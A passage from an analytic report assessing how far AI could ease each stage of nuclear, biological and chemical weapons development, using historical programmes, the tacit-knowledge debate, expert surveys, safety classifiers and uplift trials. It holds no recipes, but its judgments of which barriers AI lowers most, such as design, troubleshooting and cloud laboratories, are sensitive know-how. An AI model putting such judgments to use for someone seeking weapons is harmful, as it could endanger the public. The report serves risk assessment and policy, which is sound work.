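| Aum Shinrikyo, chemical | The same sect | Nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 | None completely; it reached delivery |

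Iraq is especially informative because one government pursued all three kinds of weapon. OTA records that its chemical programme produced poor-quality nerve agent. The biological programme ended without a working weapon, and the nuclear programme, by far the most expensive, did not get past producing the material. The nuclear and chemical results fit OTA's comparison, but the biological result fits badly with the idea that a state can have a large arsenal for under $10 million. Iraq is only one case, and its three programmes differed in age and priority. Military defeat also ended the nuclear programme, so nobody knows how much longer it would have needed.

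Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, shows a similar contrast outside government. It killed more than a dozen people in a chemical attack, but its biological effort failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that the sect's organisation, resources and stable surroundings made it more like a state than like most terrorist groups. Its biological failure therefore suggests that groups with less money and stability would probably struggle too. It provides little evidence about a person who already has specialist training and access to a laboratory.

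The Soviet case shows that a large programme does not guarantee results. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) examines why the Soviet government decided to set up a large programme based on the new biotechnology at about the time the United States was closing its own. The Soviet programme's civilian cover was a pharmaceutical organisation that dated from 1973 and had some forty research and production facilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that Soviet achievements in the 1960s were similar to American ones, even though the Soviets had started twenty years earlier. She adds that the enormous expansion of the following two decades produced no weapon based on a genetically engineered agent.

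Whether these programmes failed depends on the definition of success, and Hymans criticised the book for not giving a clear one. He believed that the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people in other weather. If a programme that supposedly had no finished anthrax weapon could do that, he argued, its technical difficulties are not very reassuring. He also suggested that a weapon for killing large numbers of people may be easier to make than a battlefield weapon, which has to act predictably and spare friendly troops.

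Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that an agent alone is not a weapon. Her test is whether the weapon can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that test, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, whatever their armed forces thought of the results, while Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo failed. Her definition is reasonable for judging programmes, but Hymans has a point, because the failure rate of programmes that were trying to satisfy generals is the wrong baseline for assessing terrorism. Hymans also notes that South Africa's biological programme achieved its main aim of supplying weapons for assassination, so its "failure" may partly reflect modest aims.

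### The argument from tacit knowledge

Some programmes disappointed their sponsors despite having enough money and scientists, which sociologists of science have explained by distinguishing tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge consists of instructions in words or symbols that people can store and copy, according to two sociologists quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, their skill would be lost when they died, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it. In that limited sense, the world could "uninvent" the bomb even if the textbooks survived. Some disarmament scholars still accept this idea. Ritchie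 (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

Their evidence comes from countries that tried to copy an existing bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year, Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote that physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project first expected the weapon to be easy to design once they had the material. The design laboratory at Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff. In 1945, one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to make a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though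 some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

The Soviet Union's four years fit OTA's view, that material is the main obstacle, about as well as they fit the argument about skill. The country was also building a nuclear industry from the ruins of a war, and Mackenzie and Spinardi themselves say that producing plutonium there took a massive effort. A better test would hold the material constant, and Michael Aaron Dennis describes something close to one in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in 2013 in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. In 1952, the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, whose designers had access to all the written knowledge of the first. Their first two tests failed. But they had chosen to try unfamiliar designs, so the failures show how inexperience hinders new work more clearly than they show how hard it is to copy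 an existing design.

Dennis also discusses Pakistan, which, if news reports are correct, received bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons from China in 1982. He judges that the gift did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because its scientists still had to learn how to build one. If so, help with both development and acquisition shortened the whole path very little. But a state that wants a lasting arsenal also needs its own supply of material, which the gift would not provide. A terrorist group that wanted only one or two bombs might not need that supply.

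Dennis expects a shortage of tacit knowledge to make a programme fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but not to stop it. Mackenzie and Spinardi likewise accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and they say that South Africa's small nuclear programme did this to some extent. For a state, the baseline should therefore treat the shortage mainly as added time and cost. A group with little money may not survive the extra years, so the delay could end its programme.

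Some of this learning takes years. Dennis reports that US laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about fifty people at that level. But those designers were improving an advanced arsenal, so ten years is not a sound estimate of the training time for a first, crude weapon.

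Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the corresponding argument for biology, partly from interviews with veterans of the Soviet and American programmes. She distinguishes two kinds of skill. People can put the first into words, but only by working alongside one another, while the second is too complex or too unconscious to explain at all. Both require personal contact, and the second also takes long collaboration to learn. Much of the knowledge therefore belongs to a particular team in a particular place. Philip Egert, reviewing her book, recounts her example of a much-disputed experiment on influenza. The article in *Science* was eight pages long, but it followed ten years of preparation and four years of research by a large team. He also cites the delays and repeated failures when the US and Soviet programmes tried to move work from one site to another.

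If skill belongs to teams, management affects how far a programme gets. Ouagrham-Gormley found that the Soviet programme suffered from rigid planning, political interference and fragmentation, and that staff sometimes falsified results. Iraq pushed out experienced scientists in favour of party loyalists. South Africa's scientists had almost complete freedom from political control, but the director used that freedom to enrich himself. Secrecy made matters worse almost everywhere because it separated people who needed to learn from each other. Ouagrham-Gormley writes in her article that small covert programmes face the same constraints as large ones, and that secrecy tightens them. A baseline that lists only materials, equipment and qualifications will therefore tend to overrate covert programmes.

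Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusion also challenges the use of stages. In the roundtable, she warned that looking at individual stages or isolated materials can only give a distorted picture of an actor's progress, because the central problem in biology is to preserve a fragile organism's properties throughout the whole process. Stages are still useful, and she relies on them herself when she says that South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo failed before weaponisation. But in addition to setting a baseline for each stage, an assessor should make separate estimates of the chance of keeping the work intact from one stage to the next and of the group's ability to hold a team together.

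### Whether the barriers have fallen

The tacit knowledge a task requires is not fixed, and the obvious reply to these arguments is that manufacturers can build skill into a machine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Companies later standardised the method, and laboratories now buy a PCR machine and train their staff to use it. Particle accelerators followed a similar course. In the 1930s, builders often could not get one running without someone from the original laboratory, but industrial customers can now order one.

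Other parts of biology have moved in the same direction. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, noted that synthetic biology was automating the construction of DNA and standardising biological components, and that newer gene-editing tools had made precise changes much easier. She left open whether arguments about tacit knowledge would still hold for these tools, and suggested asking which skills each one requires and which it makes unnecessary. A laboratory can also pay a company to do some tasks. It then needs money and a plausible reason instead of skill, so part of the difficulty moves from production to acquisition. That can make the work more visible, since a supplier may ask questions and keep records.

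Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not accept that such changes have removed the main obstacle. She calls it a misconception that new technology is a "black box" anyone can use regardless of training. In her view, equal access to equipment, documents and materials has not produced equal results because success still depends on teams that build specific skills over a long time. One of her main examples is the Soviet Union's fruitless work on engineered agents. Alexander Montgomery, the fourth reviewer, did not think the Soviet programme was a good test of whether genetic engineering could lead to new weapons, because it had so many other problems that he wondered how it had produced anything useful at all.

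Both sides have good evidence for part of what they claim. The history of PCR shows that a specific skill can go from rare to routine within a couple of decades, but it does not show that anyone has automated the whole path. No machine can supply the organisation that the failed programmes lacked. A fair baseline would rate individual tasks as less difficult where reliable equipment or services now exist, and keep a substantial allowance for troubleshooting and for joining the tasks together. Whether AI can supply some of the missing experience is a separate question, and the answer depends on an accurate baseline.

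An assessor who wants to know what AI has added therefore needs a present-day baseline, with today's instruments, commercial services and published methods but without AI. Someone who instead compares an AI user in 2026 with OTA's 1993 account will credit AI with more than thirty years of improvements in laboratory equipment.

### How far the record can be trusted

Any probability estimated from this history rests on very few cases. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book draws on five programmes and explains their results with eight factors, three of them internal, such as management style, and five external, such as economic circumstances. With more factors than cases, no one can work out how much each factor contributed. Montgomery asked for a table comparing the five programmes on every factor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the interactions are so complex that a table might oversimplify them,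 which may be true, but it also makes the theory hard to test. Hymans offered a rival reading of the Soviet programme, in which its size and fragmentation helped scientists by giving them somewhere to hide from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects that reading, and there are too few cases to settle the disagreement.

Secret programmes are missing from the record, and nobody knows how many there are. The Arms Control Association notes that outsiders knew very little about the American and Soviet biological programmes between 1972 and 1989, and that much of what they know now emerged after 1991. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, the full size of the Soviet effort became clear only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. An analyst writing in 1985 could not have reliably included the largest biological programme in the comparison. The Federation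 of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a notice of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quotes them as saying they cannot rule out that Russia still maintains parts of an offensive programme.

The known programmes are not a representative sample, because they came to light for particular reasons, such as defection, defeat in war or an attack. Undiscovered programmes may have been more successful, because a competent programme would be better at hiding. But they may also include small efforts that collapsed early and left no trace, and counting those would lower the apparent success rate. An assessor can therefore defend a wider range of estimates for the success rate, but not a shift in one direction.

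Databases of terrorist incidents contain far more cases. Meredith Hutchens, a graduate student, reports in the Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats* (2025) that the Global Terrorism Database lists 209,706 attacks in about fifty years, 36 of them with a biological weapon. That is roughly one attack in 5,800, and fewer than one biological attack a year.

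This figure is a useful check on alarming forecasts, but it measures the share of all terrorist attacks that used a biological weapon, not how hard it is to carry one out. To estimate that difficulty, we would have to divide the number of successes by the number of serious attempts, including those that ended without public notice. Suppose 36 groups reached an attack. The barriers would be low if 50 groups had made a serious attempt and very high if 5,000 had, but the database would record 36 attacks either way. The count also doesn't measure severity. In 1984, followers of the cult leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh used salmonella to make people ill in Oregon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley leaves that attack out of her book because it was a crude attempt at local contamination, but a simple count of biological attacks would give it the same weight as an attack with a mass-casualty weapon.

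Rarity may also reflect a lack of interest, since groups often prefer conventional weapons. One reason, according to Egert, is that a group can carry out a conventional attack on a chosen date, while a biological weapon might be ready only years later, if ever. If that preference explains most of the low count, the count is weak evidence of difficulty. Lack of interest and difficulty are also hard to separate, because a group may lose interest when the work looks hard. Beliefs about difficulty can change faster than the difficulty itself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, as writing that the group took notice of biological weapons because its enemies kept saying they were easy to make. An assessment that exaggerates how much AI helps could have the same effect.

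The historical record mostly describes states and large, well-funded organisations, so it is most useful for assessing them. Even for these actors, a failure in one setting is weak evidence about another. Montgomery raised the possibility of letting hostile actors waste their efforts on biological weapons, given how hard these are to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected that one programme may succeed where another fails, and that US intelligence has a poor record of telling which programmes can succeed. There is hardly any history of attempts by lone novices, so an assessor has to get their baseline from people who attempt comparable harmless tasks without AI. That baseline covers only the stages that those tasks resemble.

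## Judging what AI could change at each stage

An AI system can make a stage easier only if it helps with whatever makes that stage hard. The barrier may be a shortage of material or experienced staff, which more information would not fix. An assessor therefore has to identify the barrier before asking what a model can do about it.

### A test for each barrier

At each stage for each weapon, an assessor can ask what kind of barrier holds the actor back, whether relevant data exist for an AI system to learn from, and whether the existing method is already good enough. The last two questions come from Bajema and Zarka, who complain that commentators often treat AI as a magic wand without asking what problem it would solve.

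| Kind of barrier | What the actor lacks | What AI might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Knowledge that someone has already written down | Find it, combine it and explain it |
| Design | A solution that nobody has published | Propose and simulate candidates, which someone still has to test |
| Skill | Practised hands and the judgement that comes with them | Advise during the work, or help to run automated equipment |
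| Material | Substances, equipment or buildings | Help with planning and buying, without supplying the things themselves |
| Detection | A way to work without attracting attention | Help either side, since authorities can use AI as well |

One stage can contain several of these barriers. A beginner who gets drawings for a boat from a chatbot still needs timber and skill with a saw to build it.

The question about data matters because AI systems learn from examples. Bajema and Zarka reason that AI can directly affect a task only if someone has turned the relevant part into data, as biotechnology companies have done with genomes, or if machines already do the work and AI can help run them. They add that AI can also affect a task indirectly, through technologies such as 3D printers and DNA synthesisers that turn digital files into physical things. The data may not exist or may be unavailable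 for tasks that have few civilian uses or whose results governments keep secret.

This reasoning is more convincing for specialised tools than for general-purpose models. A program that predicts one property of a molecule needs many measured examples of that property, whereas a large language model can sometimes draw on textbooks and neighbouring fields to give useful advice about a task that isn't in its training data. When data are missing, an assessor should expect less help from AI but shouldn't rule it out.

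Bajema and Zarka point out that scientists and engineers solved many of the problems of weapons development decades ago, so AI may offer only marginal gains over existing methods. Their interviewees added that most non-state groups, and many states, prefer methods they already know. But a method that is good enough for one actor may be too difficult for another. A chatbot that helps a beginner follow an existing method may determine whether the beginner succeeds, even though it doesn't improve the method. Asking whether AI improves on existing methods therefore works best for actors who have already mastered them.

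Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also wants assessors to look beyond a single stage. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she asks whether a technology's effects extend beyond the stage it helps, what complications it introduces, and whether using it requires its own expertise. A design tool that proposes a hundred candidates also gives its user a hundred candidates to test, which may add to the backlog if testing was already the slow part.

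### What specialists expected

Over a year, Bajema and Zarka asked specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons questions of this kind about the next five to ten years. They used a literature review and interviews to design a survey of about 150 questions, some answered on a rating scale and others in writing. Respondents answered the parts that matched their expertise and interests, and could skip questions outside their field. Most core questions drew 20 to 42 respondents on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. Experts from government, universities and industry then discussed the results at a workshop and used forecasting techniques to develop plausible scenarios.

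The main conclusion was that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Respondents expected it to speed up many parts of weapons development and to mostly benefit actors who already had expertise and resources. They expected the greatest near-term effect in planning, support for operations, and disinformation. Much of that help does not involve making a weapon, so an assessment limited to laboratory work would not cover it.

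The study's appendix qualifies this conclusion. For biological and chemical weapons, it lists mid-level actors as likely to gain the most, such as scientists who know their subject but have never worked on a weapon. The main text ranks states with strong technical resources first. Both passages treat some prior competence as necessary, but they differ on how much. This difference matters a lot to an assessor because there are far more trained scientists than state weapons programmes.

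The study has several limitations. The published overview uses phrases such as "most respondents" and "strong consensus" but gives no percentages, so a reader can't distinguish a narrow majority from near unanimity. On a question with 17 respondents, one changed answer would move the result by about six percentage points. The respondents came mostly from the United States and allied countries, and Bajema and Zarka deliberately favoured specialists who advise or support government. This was reasonable because there are few historical cases or datasets on AI and these weapons. But people who have spent their careers studying the obstacles to these weapons may be slow to notice when one becomes easier to overcome.

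The study appeared in September 2025, so the opinions also predate the AI models of 2026. The finding about fissile material should last, because a better model does not make the material easier to obtain. But findings that depend on chatbots making mistakes, or on novices being unable to operate specialist software, could be outdated within a year or two. Bajema and Zarka describe current models as prototypes and warn that their assessment could change quickly.

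### Development

Development consists mainly of information and design problems, which suit AI better than the work at any later stage. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help develop all three kinds of weapon, but how much it helps depends on what is already public and what remains to be invented.

For nuclear weapons, the basic science is in the open literature, but the critical design details are classified. A chatbot can explain the science, which was never much of an obstacle for a state. Most survey respondents agreed that predictive AI could help with simulation and other design work if good data were available. Many actors lack such data because the states that hold them keep them secret. Established nuclear powers have the data but have already refined their designs. Bajema and Zarka therefore think the effect could be greater for a country newly seeking nuclear weapons, provided it has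 scientists and some useful data. They also warn that as nuclear-armed states digitise more of their design information, more of it becomes vulnerable to theft.

Biological development has far more public data and civilian research, and specialised design tools have advanced most visibly there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes researchers who used a model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first generative design at the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. The report also notes that AI-generated designs often fail, so researchers must test them to find the few that work. Even so, testing a batch of AI designs can take much less time than producing designs by hand, which helps people who have a laboratory and know how to use it.

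Many of these tools are easy to obtain. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the highest-performing tools therefore had high potential for misuse and was fully open source. Developers have also begun to add chat interfaces, which let people without specialist training use the tools. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much more accessible this makes the tools, or on whether novices or experts benefit more.

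The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1993 that known biological agents required no advanced research, and an actor content with a known agent has little use for a tool that designs new ones. Design is therefore not necessarily the bottleneck, even when design tools are available. These tools mainly extend what states and skilled groups could do.

The position for chemical weapons is similar. Survey respondents strongly agreed that predictive AI could help to estimate toxicity and screen molecules for particular properties, and many noted that such tools already existed. Bengio and colleagues mention an early demonstration in which researchers took a tool meant to make molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic. The researchers did this design work on a computer, and producing a stock of usable agent would require much more. Bajema and Zarka also see little incentive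 to innovate, since existing methods for many traditional agents are effective.

### Acquisition

At the acquisition stage, advice from AI can only partly overcome the barriers. A chatbot can tell an inexperienced actor what kinds of equipment the work requires and help organise the purchases. Survey respondents thought AI could also help with deception, though for biological weapons they expected existing customer checks and the need for hands-on skill to limit the effect.

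The benefit varies with what the actor has to obtain. Most fissile material is under guard or international safeguards, so better advice about buying does little for a nuclear programme at this stage. A chemical programme needs large quantities of precursors, which Bajema and Zarka still consider hard to acquire. Biological equipment is widely available, although access to dangerous agents is tightly controlled. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says she thinks analysts who are used to nuclear weapons often look for the wrong barrier in biology. They look for control over material and technology, find that biological equipment is on open sale, and wrongly conclude that biological weapons must be easy to make.

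Trouble buying equipment can also create technical problems that test a programme's skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observes that export controls force a covert programme to collect equipment from several sources, and that the pieces may not suit one another or the programme's needs. The staff then have to experiment until everything works together, which exposes gaps in their knowledge. An AI system that found another supplier would solve the purchasing problem, but the staff would still have to get the equipment to work together.

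AI could make detection harder or easier to avoid. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano of the US National Defense University describe how AI could search commercial and scientific records for suspicious patterns of purchases faster than any human team. They also expect violators to use AI for concealment, but they measure neither effect. An assessor therefore has no basis for assuming that either side will gain more.

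### Production

AI does not remove the large differences between the three weapons at this stage. Software can recommend adjustments to a plant that makes fissile material, or predict a breakdown, but a state still has to build, supply and staff the plant, and run it for long enough. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI can't produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium and does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear programme. A group without an industrial base is therefore about as far from making its own material as it was before AI.

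A state that already has such a base might still save time. Bajema and Zarka mention maintenance, supply chains, making ordinary components and running existing processes more efficiently. Survey respondents expected 3D printing and robotics to bring incremental advantages for parts other than the nuclear material, but doubted their value for the most specialised items. A commentary in the appendix goes further and suggests that AI combined with these technologies could significantly reduce production barriers. The survey answers seem the better guide because, unlike the commentary, they distinguish between kinds of component.

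Whether such savings matter depends on whether they shorten the slowest stage. In an example with invented figures, a state needs eight years to produce enough material and three years for design and engineering, and does both at once. An AI system that halved the design work would not bring the first weapon forward, but one that shortened production by a tenth would bring it forward by almost ten months. A modest improvement in running an existing plant could therefore matter more than a large one in design. No source cited here measures either effect for a weapons programme.

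Producing biological weapons depends heavily on skill. Bajema and Zarka's survey respondents saw AI and automation as a major help in scaling up, especially for well-resourced actors. But the same appendix, in its account of wider trends, describes AI's impact on scale-up as limited. The two may differ because the survey looked at what automation could do in a good facility, while the account of trends describes what AI does at present. Either way, the study gives no firm basis for a single rating.

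Chemical production lies between the other two. It needs no rare material comparable to plutonium and involves no living organism, but the work is dangerous to the people who do it. Respondents valued AI for improving and controlling chemical processes, especially with robotics, but rejected the idea that it could automate most of the work. Bajema and Zarka report that automated synthesis lags behind automation in biology. A production worker who follows a chatbot's mistaken advice may also be injured, and an assessment that considers only good advice would leave out this risk.

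### Weaponisation

Bajema and Zarka are most sceptical about AI's value for turning a biological agent into a weapon. The work has few civilian uses, so there is little relevant data, and they say AI does not solve the problem of keeping an agent alive and effective. Annett and colleagues take almost the opposite view, that AI-based optimisation can substantially reduce the traditional barriers, including stability and production.

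Neither work contains an experiment that would resolve the disagreement. Bajema and Zarka rely on the opinions of several dozen specialists, while Annett and colleagues reason about what the technology could do. Much of the disagreement is over what an AI system can learn from civilian products with different requirements. If much of that knowledge applies to weapons, the shortage of weapons data matters less than Bajema and Zarka suppose. Someone would still have to make and test the product, so a successful prediction would shorten the experiments but not replace them.

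Secrecy creates a similar shortage of data for nuclear weapons. AI may help with engineering and simulation, but a state that has never tested a weapon has few measurements of its own to check a simulation against. Bajema and Zarka also argue that AI cannot replace hands-on experience in assembling and maintaining nuclear systems. For chemical weapons, they expect AI to help somewhat with designing devices, but again stress that the actor would need considerable practical expertise and experimentation.

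Their appendix nevertheless lists potential uses of AI at this stage for all three types of weapon. Such a list records conceivable uses, and even a long one may contain nothing that solves the problem that made past programmes fail. An assessor should therefore not treat its entries as evidence of a large effect.

### Delivery

Much of the planning around delivery resembles civilian logistics, for which plenty of data exist. Survey respondents agreed that AI could help with this planning for biological and chemical weapons, but said its effectiveness would depend on the data and on adapting to events as they happened. Real conditions remain hard to predict, especially for biological weapons, so a plan presented with confidence may still be poor.

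Nuclear delivery mainly concerns states with missiles or aircraft, whose guidance and maintenance AI might improve. The more prominent debate about AI and nuclear weapons is over the use of these weapons by states that already have them. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) includes a section by Alice Saltini on AI in the command and control systems of nuclear-armed states. Saltini sees possible benefits for intelligence, and dangers from unreliable outputs, cyberattacks and bad decisions in a crisis. Those dangers are serious, but they need a separate assessment because they don't bring any new actor closer to a weapon.

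Respondents were most united on disinformation, and strongly agreed that generative AI could spread panic and obstruct the response to a biological or chemical attack. Bajema and Zarka add that a fabricated attack could have more impact than an actual chemical one. Someone could therefore cause some of this harm without completing any stage, so the harm is a poor measure of progress towards a weapon.

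### What is public about AI and nuclear secrets

Outsiders have trouble testing whether an AI model can help with nuclear design, because they would need secret information to judge its answers. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying that the sensitivity of this information makes the risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone. The obvious partner is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile. Anthropic says it began evaluation work with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories in April 2024 and was the first leading AI developer to enter such a collaboration.

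The best-documented product is a classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the company developed it with the NNSA and the national laboratories to distinguish concerning conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones, and it was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary testing. FedScoop reports that the work started from a list of risk indicators drawn up by the NNSA. The developers then tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts rather than private conversations, and the agency checked its classifications. Anthropic has since deployed it on Claude traffic and says early data suggest it works well on real conversations.

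The accuracy figure measures how well the classifier recognises a worrying conversation, not how much a model could help someone who managed to have one. An assessor can therefore cite this work as evidence of a safeguard, but not as evidence that nuclear uplift is large or small.

Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI agreed to give about 15,000 scientists access to its models and to install one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The laboratories plan to use the models in, among other things, a programme to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials, and OpenAI researchers with security clearances will review how the laboratories apply them. The agreement shows that an established nuclear state expects to benefit from AI, but it is much weaker evidence that a newcomer would benefit, because a newcomer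 would lack the laboratories' data and staff.

Broader government testing has also grown. *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* (Reuters, May 2026) describes agreements that let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine models before release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards. Its remit covers national security generally, so it is unclear from that total how many evaluations concerned nuclear weapons.

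### Can AI replace hands-on skill?

The main dispute about the later stages is whether AI reduces the need for tacit knowledge. Everyone involved accepts that models can supply written information, but they disagree about how much of what a skilled person contributes has been, or could be, written down.

In a Soviet case from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's article, an institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The written protocols were not enough, even for a state facility with trained staff, and the plant could not produce the weapon until some of the original scientists came to work beside the staff there. Adapting the process to the site then took another three years, for a total of five, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

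An AI adviser falls somewhere between the protocol and the visiting scientists. Unlike a document, it can answer questions and respond to a description of what went wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that some models can also give advice in real time by video and audio. But the visitors could handle the equipment and notice things their hosts would not have thought to mention. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of a worker who notices a contaminated culture by its faint smell before anything looks wrong under a microscope. A camera would not detect the smell, and a beginner might not know to report it.

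Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to defining tacit knowledge as laboratory tips that someone could write down with enough effort. In her view, this definition leaves out the unconscious and shared skills that her earlier work described. Like Bajema and Zarka, she argues that people without training cannot tell when an AI system's instructions contain a serious mistake. Even perfect instructions would need adjusting to local conditions and would not give people the skill to follow them.

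The other side points to what models can already do. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and conclude that AI can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center goes further and says that language models and open-source biological tools can substitute for knowledge that once took decades to acquire. A February 2026 article in War on the Rocks makes the strongest claim, that the knowledge threshold for developing a biological weapon has collapsed.

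The troubleshooting result is strong evidence against the view that only an experienced person can diagnose a failed experiment. It also weakens the argument from AI errors, since a novice with a good model might receive better diagnoses than most specialists could give. However, the test measured answers to questions that specialists had already put into words. A novice at the bench has to notice the problem, describe it accurately and carry out the remedy. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a writer at the University of Virginia, also distinguishes a score on a computer test from what a person can do at the bench. "Collapsed" therefore goes well beyond this evidence, which covers diagnosis but not the physical work.

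Laboratory automation poses a more direct challenge, because a machine might do the physical work as well. Annett and colleagues write that AI can help operate sophisticated equipment more precisely and help run cloud laboratories, where customers direct experiments remotely. They expect this to ease shortages of staff and resources, and to spread work over so many sites that illicit activity becomes harder to recognise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) had already raised the possibility that non-state groups might use cloud laboratories to outsource some of the experimental expertise they lack. Vogel, in *AI and Bio Threat Assessments*, records remote, on-demand production of biological weapons as a concern for the future.

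Like other outsourcing, using a cloud laboratory reduces the skill a customer needs but makes the customer more visible. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) lists cloud laboratories among the points where a digital design could become physical biological material, and recommends adaptive screening and monitoring there. How much cloud laboratories help an attacker will depend partly on how well these checks work.

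An actor who owns automated equipment avoids the outside company but has to buy the machines and keep them running. Bajema and Zarka report that automation has so far created new demands for tacit knowledge without eliminating the old ones, and that safety requirements and the variability of living things limit its effect. Commercial effort can reduce the need for tacit knowledge when a technique is widely useful, as it did with PCR, but tasks that few civilian customers need are less likely to attract the same investment.

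The sceptics have better evidence on integration, which means carrying a result intact through every stage. Historical programmes struggled with it, and neither troubleshooting tests nor automated instruments cover it. For individual laboratory tasks, the case that AI erodes barriers is stronger than Bajema and Zarka's respondents allowed, and it has strengthened as models have improved. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley suggests observing scientists who use AI in their experiments and recording what difficulties they meet and how they overcome them. This would be more informative than debating more historical examples, although it would not show how the same tools affect novices.

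### What the 2026 evidence adds

Measurements increasingly support the view that AI could help people develop these weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the best general-purpose models approach or exceed expert performance on a range of tests related to biological and chemical weapons. Trials with human participants have given more mixed results. AI agents can now operate both laboratory equipment and biological design tools, but most evaluations still examine one tool at a time. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether such tests overestimate or underestimate the risk.

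The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the AI model Beam adds no material biological-weapons capability beyond what open-weight models already provide. This conclusion is based on tests of Beam's knowledge, its performance as an agent and its refusals, and on a study of human users. Comparing Beam with open-weight models is useful for deciding whether to release it, but does not show how much Beam helps compared with a world without AI.

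There is less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological weapons, and Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators have paid them less attention. Beam's developers used a standard multiple-choice test, and they caution that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability. Under the barrier test, such a result is relevant to information but not to skill, material or detection.

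The table below shows AI's likely effect at each stage and the level of confidence the sources support. "High" means the sources agree and cite a physical reason or direct evidence. "Moderate" means they broadly agree but rely mainly on expert opinion. "Low" means they conflict or offer little evidence.

| Stage | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Some help with simulation and engineering, mainly for states with their own data. **Moderate** | Clear help with searching, planning and proposing designs that still need testing. **High** for trained users, **low** for novices | Clear help with predicting properties, though many actors do not need new designs. **Moderate** |
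| Acquisition | Little effect on access to fissile material. **High** | Some help with identifying and organising purchases; controls on dangerous agents remain. **Moderate** | Some help with purchases; large quantities of precursors remain hard to get. **Moderate** |
| Production | No substitute for an industrial plant. **High**. Possible efficiency gains in an existing one. **Low** | Help with troubleshooting and automation, of disputed size. **Low** | Some help with running processes; handling and scale remain difficult. **Moderate** |
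| Weaponisation | Some engineering help; practical experience still needed. **Moderate** | Anything from little help to a substantial reduction in barriers. **Low** | Some help with device design; experiments still needed. **Low** |
| Delivery | Improvements for states that already have delivery systems. **Moderate** | Help with planning; real conditions remain unpredictable. **Moderate** | Help with planning. **Moderate** |

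## Measuring uplift: what the trials tested and found

To find out whether AI helps people, researchers need an experiment that compares people using an AI system with people as similar as possible who work without it. Gupta and colleagues mention an early classroom exercise in which people with no scientific training used chatbots to find information that has both peaceful and harmful uses. It had no group without a chatbot, so nobody could tell how much of this information an ordinary search would have found.

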